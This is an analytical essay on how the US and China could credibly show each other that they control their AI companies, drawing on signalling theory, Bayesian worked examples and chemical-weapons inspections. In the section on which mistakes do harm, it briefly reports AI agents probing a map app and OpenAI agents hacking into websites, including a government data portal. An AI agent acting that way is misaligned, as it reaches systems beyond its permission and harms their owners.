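# How a government could show a rival that it controls its AI firms

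## Why a rival's belief about control matters, and what each side believes now

Private companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models. The two governments have begun to discuss limits on such models, but the companies would have to keep any limit and may lose a great deal of money by doing so. Each government therefore has to judge whether the other means what it promises and whether that government could make its firms comply.

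The second question became more pressing on 20 November 2026, when US President Donald Trump, back from a summit in Shenzhen, told reporters that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply in the two countries.

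Suppose the first guardrail is a narrow rule that neither country will let a company release a model that can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale until the software's owners have had time to fix them. Models with something like this ability already exist. The American company Anthropic kept its model Mythos from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

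American officials would then have to ask whether Beijing would notice a start-up in Hangzhou training such a model, and whether the start-up would shelve it when told to. Chinese officials would have to ask whether the White House could stop an American company that has good lawyers and a product ready to sell. If American firms hold back and Chinese firms do not, the United States gives up part of its lead and gets nothing in return. Trump expressed this fear to CBS, saying that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put his country in "a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

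Control here means a government's ability to learn what its AI firms are doing and to make them start, stop or change that work, even against their interest. For an agreement, the rival's belief about this control matters as much as the control itself. A rival that thinks the control is weak will give little in return for the government's promise, even if the control is strong.

### The firms and the offices

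The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Mythos; Google, with its DeepMind laboratory; Elon Musk's xAI; and Meta. They depend on chips from Nvidia, and several also rely on cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which own the data centres where models run.

No single American office governs these firms. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, which tests advanced models that developers submit voluntarily, and the bureau that runs export controls. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, are customers with strong views about what they buy. The Justice Department can prosecute the firms.

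China's best-known AI developers include the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and the large internet companies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services offered to the public. Another body, SASAC, supervises companies owned by the central government and pushes them to invest in computing capacity. The Communist Party also has its own channels into companies. Fangcun AI, a company with roots in Tsinghua University, is one of the country's few independent AI evaluators, according to Khaleej Times.

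### Four parts of control

A government needs four things to hold back a model: legal authority, knowledge of what firms do, compliance even when it hurts firms' interests, and reach over every relevant firm. It can have any one of these without the others.

Legal authority means that the government may give the order and that courts and officials will uphold it. This is unsettled in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and offered developers a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access before release. Around the same time, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Access did change, but officials, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and laboratories appear to have improvised the decision together, and The Cairo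 Review finds no clear answer as to who had the right to make it.

Officials cannot stop a training run they do not know about. In the Fable 5 case, public reporting suggests that AWS raised the alarm, so the government may have depended on one company to tell it about another. Chinese regulators may have a similar difficulty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid of revealing things that could hurt their reputation. He was talking about publicity abroad, but a firm with that fear has some reason to withhold information from its regulator too.

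A firm's compliance is evidence of government control only when the firm loses something by complying. Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos, so the episode is almost no evidence about Washington's power over the company. AFP reports that Chinese companies are deliberately scaling back their models' hacking abilities, but they may be doing so because Beijing told them to or because they worried about customers. Better evidence would be a firm that wants to release a model and stands to lose by waiting, but waits because the government told it to.

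A government's control also has to reach every laboratory, because a single one outside it can defeat a limit that all the others respect. This is especially true if that laboratory publishes its model's parameters, since nobody can recall them once they have been downloaded. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. This practice also makes Beijing's control harder to judge, because it lets a Chinese firm train a model in a data centre that Chinese inspectors cannot enter.

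Weakness in one part weakens the whole. Suppose an American analyst gives Beijing an 80 per cent chance on each part and treats the parts as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Real estimates would not be independent, and strength in one part can even weaken another, since a firm that fears harsh punishment has more reason to hide what it does. Still, the arithmetic helps to explain how someone can rate a government highly on every part and yet doubt that it could deliver.

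Control is different from ownership, though people often confuse the two. A government can hold shares in a company and know little about its training runs. In June 2026, Trump took an interest in government stakes in the leading laboratories, and his administration already holds one in the chipmaker Intel, but a stake does not by itself give officials the power to stop a release. Beijing has many ways to make a private laboratory serve national ends without changing its legal owner.

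Influence is weaker than control. American laboratories listen to the government because they want its help with chips, electricity, permits and contracts. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models, whether or not a rule requires it. Firms will meet that kind of expectation only while the government's goodwill is worth more to them than what they give up. An agreement to hold back a valuable model would have to keep working even when releasing the model was worth more to the firm than that goodwill.

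A leader's stated intentions for AI don't show whether the government can control its firms. Xi has called for AI to be "always under human control". Trump said after the Washington summit of September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When a firm breaks a limit, the rival will find it hard to tell whether the government could not stop it or did not try.

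Some promises require little control over companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. That promise covers armed forces, which already take orders from the two governments, unlike the companies that a promise about unreleased commercial models would cover.

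### From regulation to nationalisation

A government has many powers over companies that fall between ordinary rules and seizure. The Cairo Review expects Washington to move through this range in stages, and each stage would strengthen a different part of its control.

| Stage | Typical powers | What it adds to control |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mandatory reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters, incident reports | Knowledge |
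| Conditional permission | Official say over risky releases, limits on publishing a model's parameters, vetting of users | Legal authority, and a test of compliance whenever officials refuse |
| Operational integration | Classified projects, government direction of computing capacity, secure facilities | Compliance, because the firm comes to depend on the state |
| Nationalisation | Formal takeover of a company | Full authority over that company, with no added reach over the others |

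The United States is partway through the first stage. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. Under Trump, the government has sought access to models without claiming formal power over them. An outright takeover would raise questions of compensation, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, so officials will probably try all their lesser powers first.

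China starts closer to state control of its AI firms than the United States does. Its officials can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, state purchasing, the allocation of computing capacity and informal instructions through the Party. The Cairo Review expects that in a crisis Beijing would tighten licensing, place Party officials deeper inside firms and demand access to models before it expropriated anyone. Either government could go further if it lost sight of what its firms were doing. The trigger might be a large training run that American officials learned about too late, or Chinese laboratories using foreign computing capacity in ways Beijing would not accept.

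### What Americans think Beijing can do

Many Americans assume that Beijing can command any Chinese firm. The Cairo Review describes a common belief in Washington that China could nationalise its leading laboratories overnight, and reports that US analysts often regard those laboratories as effectively state-owned.

Trump has put the idea more bluntly than most, telling Fox News in September 2026 that "President Xi is the guardrail", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. On CBS on 8 November, he said that China has no guardrails except that "whatever President Xi says goes", according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times. Another account attributes that phrase to the interviewer, Ross Douthat, while Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* attributes it to Trump, in reply to Douthat's point that China has the guardrails of a totalitarian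 state. Whoever said it, Trump accepted the description and went on to compare himself with Xi, saying that his own word was strong, though not quite as strong as Xi's.

Trump describes American control in similarly personal terms. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports that he told *Time* his guardrail is the Justice Department and that companies should otherwise police themselves. On CBS he said that the head of a large AI company, whom he would not name, had been warned to get ready for prison. On Fox he boasted of how fast his administration had shut Anthropic out of government work, a move a federal judge had already ruled illegal. These claims are about punishment and leave open what the government could do about a dangerous model whose release broke no law.

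The Cairo Review calls the American belief that China could nationalise its AI laboratories overnight partly true and mostly misleading. Beijing has the power to force a takeover, but it wants frontier performance from the laboratories, and for that they need elite engineers, open research networks, paying customers and room to experiment. A laboratory that loses its best researchers after a takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The argument therefore bears more on Beijing's willingness to use force than on its ability. An order to delay one model would disrupt a laboratory much less than a takeover, so even if the Cairo Review is right, China could still comply with a narrow limit.

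Another doubt is whether Xi gets accurate information. L.A. Times' *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026), an opinion column, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese officials withhold bad news from him, sometimes invent good news, and wait for direction from the top before acting. The report covers the economy, appointments and diplomacy, so it is indirect evidence about AI. If officials treat AI accidents the same way, Xi's orders may come too late even if he has the final say.

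### What Chinese analysts think Washington can do

Chinese estimates of American control are harder to establish. In a familiar Marxist reading of the United States, investors and companies set the pace of AI and the government follows. An analyst who held that view would expect the White House to give way as soon as a limit cost the large firms real money. It is unclear how many people in Beijing hold this view about AI, and the better-documented Chinese reading of 2026 suggests the opposite. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically important.

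Chen Liang of Singapore Management University also disagrees with the idea that capital is in charge. In a commentary summarised by SMU, he argues that the clash over Anthropic showed that frontier AI is inseparable from state power. He says both governments are tightening control, Washington by reacting to events and Beijing by planning.

Apart from any doubts about companies, Beijing has reason to doubt that Trump can keep American promises. Days before he and Xi embraced in Shenzhen, his own departments had issued new restrictions on chips. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing attributes those restrictions to divisions inside the administration. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver what he promised after Democrats won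 both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Both were talking about trade and chips, but a rival has some reason to wonder whether a president who struggles to hold his own departments to one policy could hold OpenAI to one.

### Which mistakes do harm

A government that overestimates a rival's control over its AI firms can mistake a firm's accident for something the state ordered. In October 2026, a team of investigators with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, was seeking information from a map app. The team linked the agents to Tencent. Tencent replied that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination and that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models. OpenAI has admitted that its own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

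If behaviour like this appeared on an American power company's network, an American official who believes that Xi controls everything Chinese firms do would look for Xi's motive. A Chinese official who thinks of American laboratories as an arm of the NSA could make the same mistake if OpenAI's agents were found on a ministry's server. In September the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for reporting such events, but a call on it won't reassure officials who think a firm could not have acted alone.

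Underestimating a rival's control does harm earlier, by making an agreement look pointless before anyone signs it. American negotiators who think Beijing cannot control half of China's AI laboratories have no reason to make concessions for a joint limit, and neither do Chinese negotiators who think American investors always get their way with Washington. The mistake is also hard to correct, because without an agreement neither side can see whether the firms would have complied.

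Trump's remarks portray Xi as very powerful and claim that China has no guardrails, although Beijing has complex rules on the use of AI. On that view, a deal is worth having because Xi can make China keep it. But Trump would have to interpret the first breach as cheating, because he doesn't allow for the possibility that a Chinese regulator missed something.

Showing more control therefore has drawbacks for a government. Once it has proved that it can stop its firms, its rival will be slower to believe that the next incident was an accident. The rival may also misunderstand the government's reason for proving it. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing is unlikely to see the restriction on Fable 5 as mainly a safety matter, and is more likely to take it as further evidence that American laboratories belong to a national-security system.

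## How to tell whether an action would change a rival's estimate

A government's statement that it controls its AI firms is poor evidence if it could make the statement just as easily without that control. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in the job market. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. Spence showed that a degree can help the employer even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that weak applicants find it harder to get than able ones. If it is hard enough for weak applicants, they will not pursue it, and the employer can tell them apart from able ones.

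The political scientist James Fearon applied this idea to states in a 1997 article. He asked how a state could convince an opponent that it was willing to fight when the opponent knew the state might be bluffing. One way is to sink costs, by spending money now that it cannot recover later. The other is to tie its own hands, by arranging to suffer if it backs down, as a leader does by making a threat in public. Fearon admitted that pure examples are rare. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money at once but also improves the state's chances in a war.

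A signal has to hurt a dishonest sender, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. It does not have to hurt an honest one, though people often assume it does. A government whose firms obey it may be able to stop a release with one phone call, while a government whose firms ignore it may be unable to stop the release whatever it does. Stopping the release is therefore good evidence of control, even when it takes little effort.

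### Four ways to pay for credibility

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Fearon's two mechanisms, sunk costs and tied hands, cover only two of the four combinations. The sender incurs sunk costs now, whatever it does later, while tied hands cost it something later, and only if it breaks its word. Quek adds instalment costs, which the sender will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can partly recover by following through.

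CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. Its case studies cover military AI, the promotion of democratic values in AI, and companies' release of language models. The paper is mostly about what governments and companies intend, so its examples need some adjusting before they apply to control.

CSET's examples of tied hands include public commitments to test AI models. Suppose the White House announces that no American company will release a powerful hacking model until software owners have had ninety days to repair the flaws it can find. If a company releases one after only twenty, the president will look weak at home and unreliable abroad. A president who knew that the companies would ignore him would have good reason not to announce this, so Beijing can take the announcement as a sign that he expects them to obey. But he may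 be wrong. A leader whose officials hide bad news from him, as Xi's reportedly do, could make such a promise in good faith and be unable to keep it.

Government spending on a testing laboratory is a sunk cost. It shows that the government cares about testing and can afford it, but not that any firm will bring its best model to the laboratory. CSET also classes licensing and registration rules as sunk costs. Companies do most of the paperwork under such rules, and the government's main burden is political conflict with the companies. A government can accept that conflict to pass a rule and then fail to enforce it.

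Quek's example of an instalment cost is the upkeep of an American nuclear base in an allied country, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for a base in NATO. CSET's AI examples are tools that account for the use of chips in data centres and long-running verification of AI systems. An office that tracks chips needs a yearly budget and truthful reports from companies, and the reports are better evidence of control than the budget. The weakness of instalment costs is that the payments may stop. A rival that expects the next Congress to close the office will not change its estimate much because of it.

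Reducible costs make a sender more believable by making it easier for the sender to do what it has said it will do. Bomb shelters are expensive, but they reduce the harm a country would suffer in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Quek finds the same logic in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. CSET's AI example is investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine more easily. A government preparing to enforce a limit on AI could hire two hundred inspectors before the limit begins. It would need these inspectors to enforce the limit, and would waste their salaries if it never did.

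Most real actions mix several kinds of cost, so Quek recommends asking what each component of an action contributes. When the action is meant to show control, it also matters whether a government with disobedient firms could have carried out each component. Such a government could build the laboratory and hire the inspectors.

### Why control differs from intention

Signalling an intention is hard because a dishonest sender can often behave like an honest one without giving up much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the extreme case of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that expected such a threat might start a war to prevent it.

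In the hardest version, everyone knows that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Sunk and instalment costs then can't show that its intentions are peaceful. An aggressive United States would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, because it could dominate everyone afterwards, so it would do whatever a peaceful one would do to avoid that war. A public promise is little better, since American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to.

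Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, though even a huge deposit might look small beside the gains from domination. They also consider actions that would make the threat impossible to carry out, such as guaranteeing that no American AI system has the relevant capabilities. Rivals would find that very hard to verify. It would also require the government to bind every American developer, so the United States would first have to show that it controls them. Overall, Patell and Guest are less pessimistic than the extreme case suggests, because real rivals would be uncertain about what AI can do and what Washington wants, and a partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

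A government can hide aggressive plans by choosing to act peacefully for years, but it can't hide a lack of control over its AI firms unless the firms cooperate, and it can't simply decide that they will.

Robert Jervis's idea of an index is a more useful test here than expense alone. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, whose meaning depends on an understanding shared by sender and receiver, from indices, which the receiver believes are tied to the quality being judged. If that quality is the ability to speak Mandarin, a certificate is a signal and an hour of fluent conversation is an index. Many well-known signals between states do badly by this standard. Quek quotes Jervis's view that Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba, for example, "could have been a bluff".

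Each part of control has its own indices. A regulator that publishes accurate details of a training run the company had kept secret must have some way of finding out what companies hide. A court that upholds an unwelcome order against a company with excellent lawyers gives evidence of legal authority. If the company then cancels a launch it has already advertised, that is evidence of compliance. If an obscure laboratory far from the capital does the same, that is evidence of reach. None of these actions has to be expensive for the government.

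An action can change a rival's estimate even if the government didn't intend it as a message. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence of state power over AI firms, though the dispute probably had little to do with them. An unplanned episode can be more convincing than a planned one because the rival has less reason to suspect it was staged.

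Evidence of control goes out of date. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties for promises about intentions that also apply to evidence of control. First, a state's character can change when its decision-makers do. A government's control can change just as quickly, for example when a court strikes down the law it relied on. Second, incentives that look large now may look small after AI has changed the balance of power or made the economy much richer. A fine that frightened a company in 2026 might seem minor two years later if the model it wanted to release had become far more valuable.

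Showing control is easier than reassurance in one respect. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than showing a willingness to fight, partly because reassuring actions often leave even an honest state more vulnerable. A government that stops a dangerous release may give up some commercial advantage, but it does not have to disarm. Showing control still faces another difficulty Yoder describes, which is that a rival often cannot tell which issue motivated an action. Beijing may not know whether Washington stopped a release because the model was dangerous, because the Pentagon wanted it first, or because the president disliked the company.

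### Calculating how far a belief should move

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. In its odds form, it compares two hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If strong and weak governments are equally likely to build a testing laboratory, the ratio is 1, and news of the laboratory should not change the rival's odds. The laboratory's price matters only if it would have deterred a weak government more than a strong one.

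In an invented example, a Chinese analyst is considering three possibilities about Washington's control over American AI firms. If control is strong, firms nearly always obey, and the government almost always punishes any that don't. If control is contested, firms often resist, and the government wins most of the disputes. If control is weak, firms resist when they like and are seldom punished. The analyst then sees an American company openly release a model that the government had told it to hold back. Later, the government punishes the company.

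| | Strong control | Contested control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's belief at the start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability that a firm openly defies the government | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Belief after the defiance | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Probability that the government punishes the defiance | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Belief after the punishment | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The third row comes from multiplying each starting belief by the probability of defiance below it, then dividing each product by their total. The products are 0.015, 0.16 and 0.18, which add up to 0.355, so the row is 0.04, 0.45 and 0.51. The last row comes from doing the same again with the probabilities of punishment.

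Each event's effect is easier to see in odds. The analyst starts with even odds between strong and weak control. Defiance is 12 times as probable under weak control as under strong control, so the odds move to 12 to 1 in favour of weak control. Punishment is 9.5 times as probable under strong control, so the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, still in favour of weak control.

Once the analyst knows about the defiance, the punishment helps Washington. It raises his belief in strong control from 0.04 to 0.11. If the government had let the matter go, that belief would have fallen below 0.01 and his belief in weak control would have risen to 0.71. But a government that publicizes a crackdown also reveals that its firms thought they could get away with defiance. Firms under strong control rarely defy the government, so the episode as a whole still lowers his belief in strong control from 0.30 to 0.11.

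Whether this is bad for an agreement depends on what the agreement requires. The analyst now thinks weak control is less than half as likely as he did at the start, so he may be happier with a deal that only requires Washington to win most of its disputes with firms eventually. He should be less happy with a limit that fails the first time anyone breaks it, such as a rule against publishing the parameters of a dangerous model, because a fine cannot undo the copying.

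Washington would have gained more if the company had obeyed and held the model back than it did from punishing the company. Using the same numbers, the analyst would have raised his belief in strong control to 0.44 and lowered his belief in weak control to 0.19. He could draw that conclusion only if he knew that the government had given the order and that the company disliked it. Otherwise, the company might not have defied the government because nobody had asked it to do anything difficult. Governments also have a reason to hide defiance, and an analyst who suspects this will give less weight to a year in which none is reported.

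### Five tests for an action

The numbers in the example are made up, and a real analyst would have trouble defending any exact figure. He can instead look for features that make an observation much more likely under strong control than under weak control. He can check whether the rival can see the action, whether it would be hard to stage, whether it goes against the firm's interest, whether favoured firms face it too, and whether the government can repeat it.

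An action passes the test of visibility only if the rival can see the government's order and the firm's response to it, as well as the result. If a model never appears, the rival can't tell from that alone whether the order succeeded, the technology failed or the firm changed its business plan. The public doesn't need to see the order or the response. A government could show the rival some of the evidence in private, or rely on the rival's intelligence services to find it. CSET points out that transparency for signalling can conflict with privacy and security, and a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned about a secret training run.

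An action is hard to stage if a weak government could not arrange a convincing imitation. Suppose the Chinese analyst suspects that the government agreed the penalty with the company in advance, and thinks that even a weak government could arrange such a show half the time. The probability of seeing a punishment under weak control is then 0.5 instead of 0.1. After the penalty, he puts the probability of weak control at 0.45 instead of 0.14, hardly lower than it was before.

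Court records, sworn testimony, lost customers and a furious management all make it less likely that a government and a firm staged a show of control. Undisclosed payments to the firm make staging more likely, because the government can buy the firm's obedience and then claim that it resulted from an order.

A government shows its control more clearly when a chief executive publicly condemns its decision to delay a model and then complies. If a minister and the chief executive announce the delay together, the rival cannot tell who persuaded whom. CSET thinks that matching words and actions from government and companies can be a powerful source of costly signals. That may be right for a joint promise, but such matching is less useful for demonstrating control.

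The firm's interest matters for the same reason. The Hangzhou start-up might hold back its hacking model after Beijing tells it to. If its customers were already nervous, the probability of its holding the model back might be 0.9 even under weak control, against 0.95 under strong control. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so an American analyst would learn almost nothing. If the start-up had instead signed up customers and promised investors a launch date, the probability under weak control might be only 0.2, and the same act would have a ratio of 4.75.

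A rival would learn more from a costly order to a favoured firm than from one to an unpopular firm, because even a weak government can usually punish a company that has no friends in the capital or has annoyed the president. A favoured firm might be one whose owner is close to the leader, or one that the government regards as a national champion. Washington's exclusion of Anthropic from government work is weak evidence of control, since the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Firms close to the leader are also the most likely to be exempted, and a limit that exempts the best-connected laboratory may be worthless.

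The government should also be able to repeat its success, because a single success may owe a great deal to a leader's personal attention or to managers who were afraid to resist. If, in the example at the bottom of the table, Washington now gives unwelcome orders to three other companies and all of them obey, the analyst's belief in strong control rises from 0.11 to 0.36. That is a little above where it started, so it takes three obedient firms to make up for one that the government had to punish. His belief in weak control drops to 0.03.

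This calculation treats the three companies' decisions as independent and control as fixed, and neither assumption is quite right. If the companies obeyed because they had just watched the government punish the first one, the analyst has partly counted a single piece of evidence three times. The penalty may also have strengthened the government's control, so that the control he is estimating changed while he was gathering evidence. He should still give more weight to a pattern across several firms than to one spectacular case.

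### How people respond to costly signals

A signal can pass all five tests and still fail if the people receiving it do not reason this way. Political scientists have run experiments on how people interpret costly signals, but mostly about threats of war. These experiments concern whether a state is willing to do something, and provide little direct evidence about whether a government can make a company obey.

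*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments in which some participants sent threats and others decided whether to give way. Senders who were randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one. Even when a threat had cost the sender nothing, 51 per cent of receivers gave way in an online experiment and 56 per cent did in a laboratory experiment with participants from MIT. A rival may therefore not notice that a signal was costly to send.

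Quek's later article compared different levels of cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost at one level: 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. These were the average ratings:

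| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high reducible costs clearly made threats more credible. High costs that tied the sender's hands had a smaller effect. The evidence for instalment costs is weaker than the article's abstract implies. A high instalment cost made threats somewhat more credible than a low one did, but its advantage over no cost was small enough to be due to chance. Among low costs, only reducible ones made threats more credible.

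For the other three kinds, a low cost produced slightly lower ratings than no cost. These differences may also be due to chance, but they fit Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal shows the sender could not manage a bigger one. If the same is true of signals of control, a token fine on a giant company could be worse than no fine.

Ranking the four mechanisms by these scores would be a mistake. When a threat costs nothing, it makes no difference whether a country pays now or later, yet the ratings for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenarios probably affected the ratings more than some of the costs did. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

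Members of the public may also differ from the officials who would judge a real signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested this with a survey experiment on decision-makers from the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how the politicians judged a country's resolve, as they did for the public. This is better evidence about leaders than a survey of ordinary Americans. The result seems to conflict with Quek's earlier games, where receivers ignored sunk costs, possibly because his participants had to decide whether to give way, while survey respondents only have to say what they think.

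Existing beliefs can also limit how much a signal changes a rival's estimate. In *The Price of Peace* (2019), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun used two survey experiments to study how the American public reacted to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Reassuring signals were most likely to change the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

Something similar could happen with control, as the earlier example shows. Two analysts can start with the same beliefs and see the same penalty, but if one assumes that the other government stages such penalties, he will end up putting the probability of weak control at 0.45, while his colleague puts it at 0.14. The gap comes from their disagreement about how a weak government behaves, not from an arithmetic error, and another penalty of the same kind won't settle that disagreement.

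Some receivers may hardly distinguish the government from its firms. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, including its Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A reader with that view would expect an American laboratory to obey Washington and might dismiss the laboratory's protests as staged, so the demonstration would do little to change his estimate.

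People may also believe bad news about a rival more readily than good news. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Participants took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but doubted conciliatory gestures even when a country withdrew a large part of its army.

It is hard to know how this bias would affect evidence of control, because such evidence can be good or bad news. When Beijing forces a company to cancel a model, an American official could conclude that Beijing can keep an agreement, or that he has one more reason to blame Beijing for whatever Chinese companies do. If he shares the bias Kim found, he will reach the second conclusion more easily, and the demonstration could make him less willing to make a deal.

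## Earlier cases of governments proving control over private actors

Officials form their view of another government over years, not in the few minutes that people in an experiment take to judge a signal. American officials have had decades to judge how well Beijing controls chemical companies, arms exporters, hackers and drug makers. Chinese officials have said much less in public about Washington's control over American companies, so these cases mostly show how American officials judged China.

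### Chemical plants, and the laboratories that stayed closed

Chemists can turn thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some ballpoint inks, into mustard gas. A country that gives up chemical weapons therefore has to answer for its private factories as well as its army. When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, each member had reason to doubt that the others knew what all their chemical companies were making.

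Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies that make or use more than a set amount of certain chemicals report this to their own government. The government passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body that sends inspectors to some of the plants to check the information. British declarations to the OPCW, for example, draw on information from industry, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

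Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention need laws that compel companies to cooperate, because the treaty would not work if companies could refuse. China issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995. It has national and provincial offices to carry out the Convention, and county offices in some areas, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). In the United States, a 1998 act lets officials obtain a search warrant when an owner will not let inspectors in. But it also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

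The OPCW (2025) lists 5,502 declarable industrial facilities in 80 countries, of which 5,072 are open to inspection. It carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it then recovered to 160, 196 and, in 2024, 200. Inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals:

| Kind of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
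|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their close relatives | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

Visiting every plant in the bottom row once would take more than thirty years at the 2024 rate. The inspectors recorded no uncertainties that year, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and 108 ended with a recommendation to add information to the declaration. Three visits were to plants listed by mistake. Trade declarations were worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of listed chemicals above the reporting threshold.

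When inspectors enter a private plant and find the equipment that the government described, they have good evidence that the government knew about the plant and could make its owner let them in. But inspectors choose sites for routine visits from the governments' own lists, so these visits can't uncover a plant that a government has missed or hidden. A member that suspects such a plant can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no member did so in 2024.

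China says it had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, records that the OPCW reached its 500th industry inspection there in 2024, so most of the 710 were at industrial plants. It is hard to tell how much these visits have changed American estimates. Paula DeSutter, the State Department's senior official for checking compliance with arms agreements, addressed a commission that advises Congress in July 2003, when the Convention was six years old. In *China's Non-Proliferation Policies*, she said the United States still believed China had an advanced chemical weapons research programme and a moderate stock of traditional agents. She thought more inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals would ease some of her concern about China's huge chemical industry. Such inspections could do little about her suspicion that the Chinese state was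 hiding something elsewhere.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no inspectors or routine checks. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk.

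Trade secrets contributed heavily to this failure. American chemical manufacturers had helped shape the chemical treaty and supported it. Drug and biotechnology companies were much more hostile to visits, because a visitor could learn a great deal from a production process or a sample of a microbe that had taken years to develop. The US government sided with these companies, partly to protect its own secrets. Because it chose not to try to open the laboratories, a foreign government could not tell whether it would have been able to.

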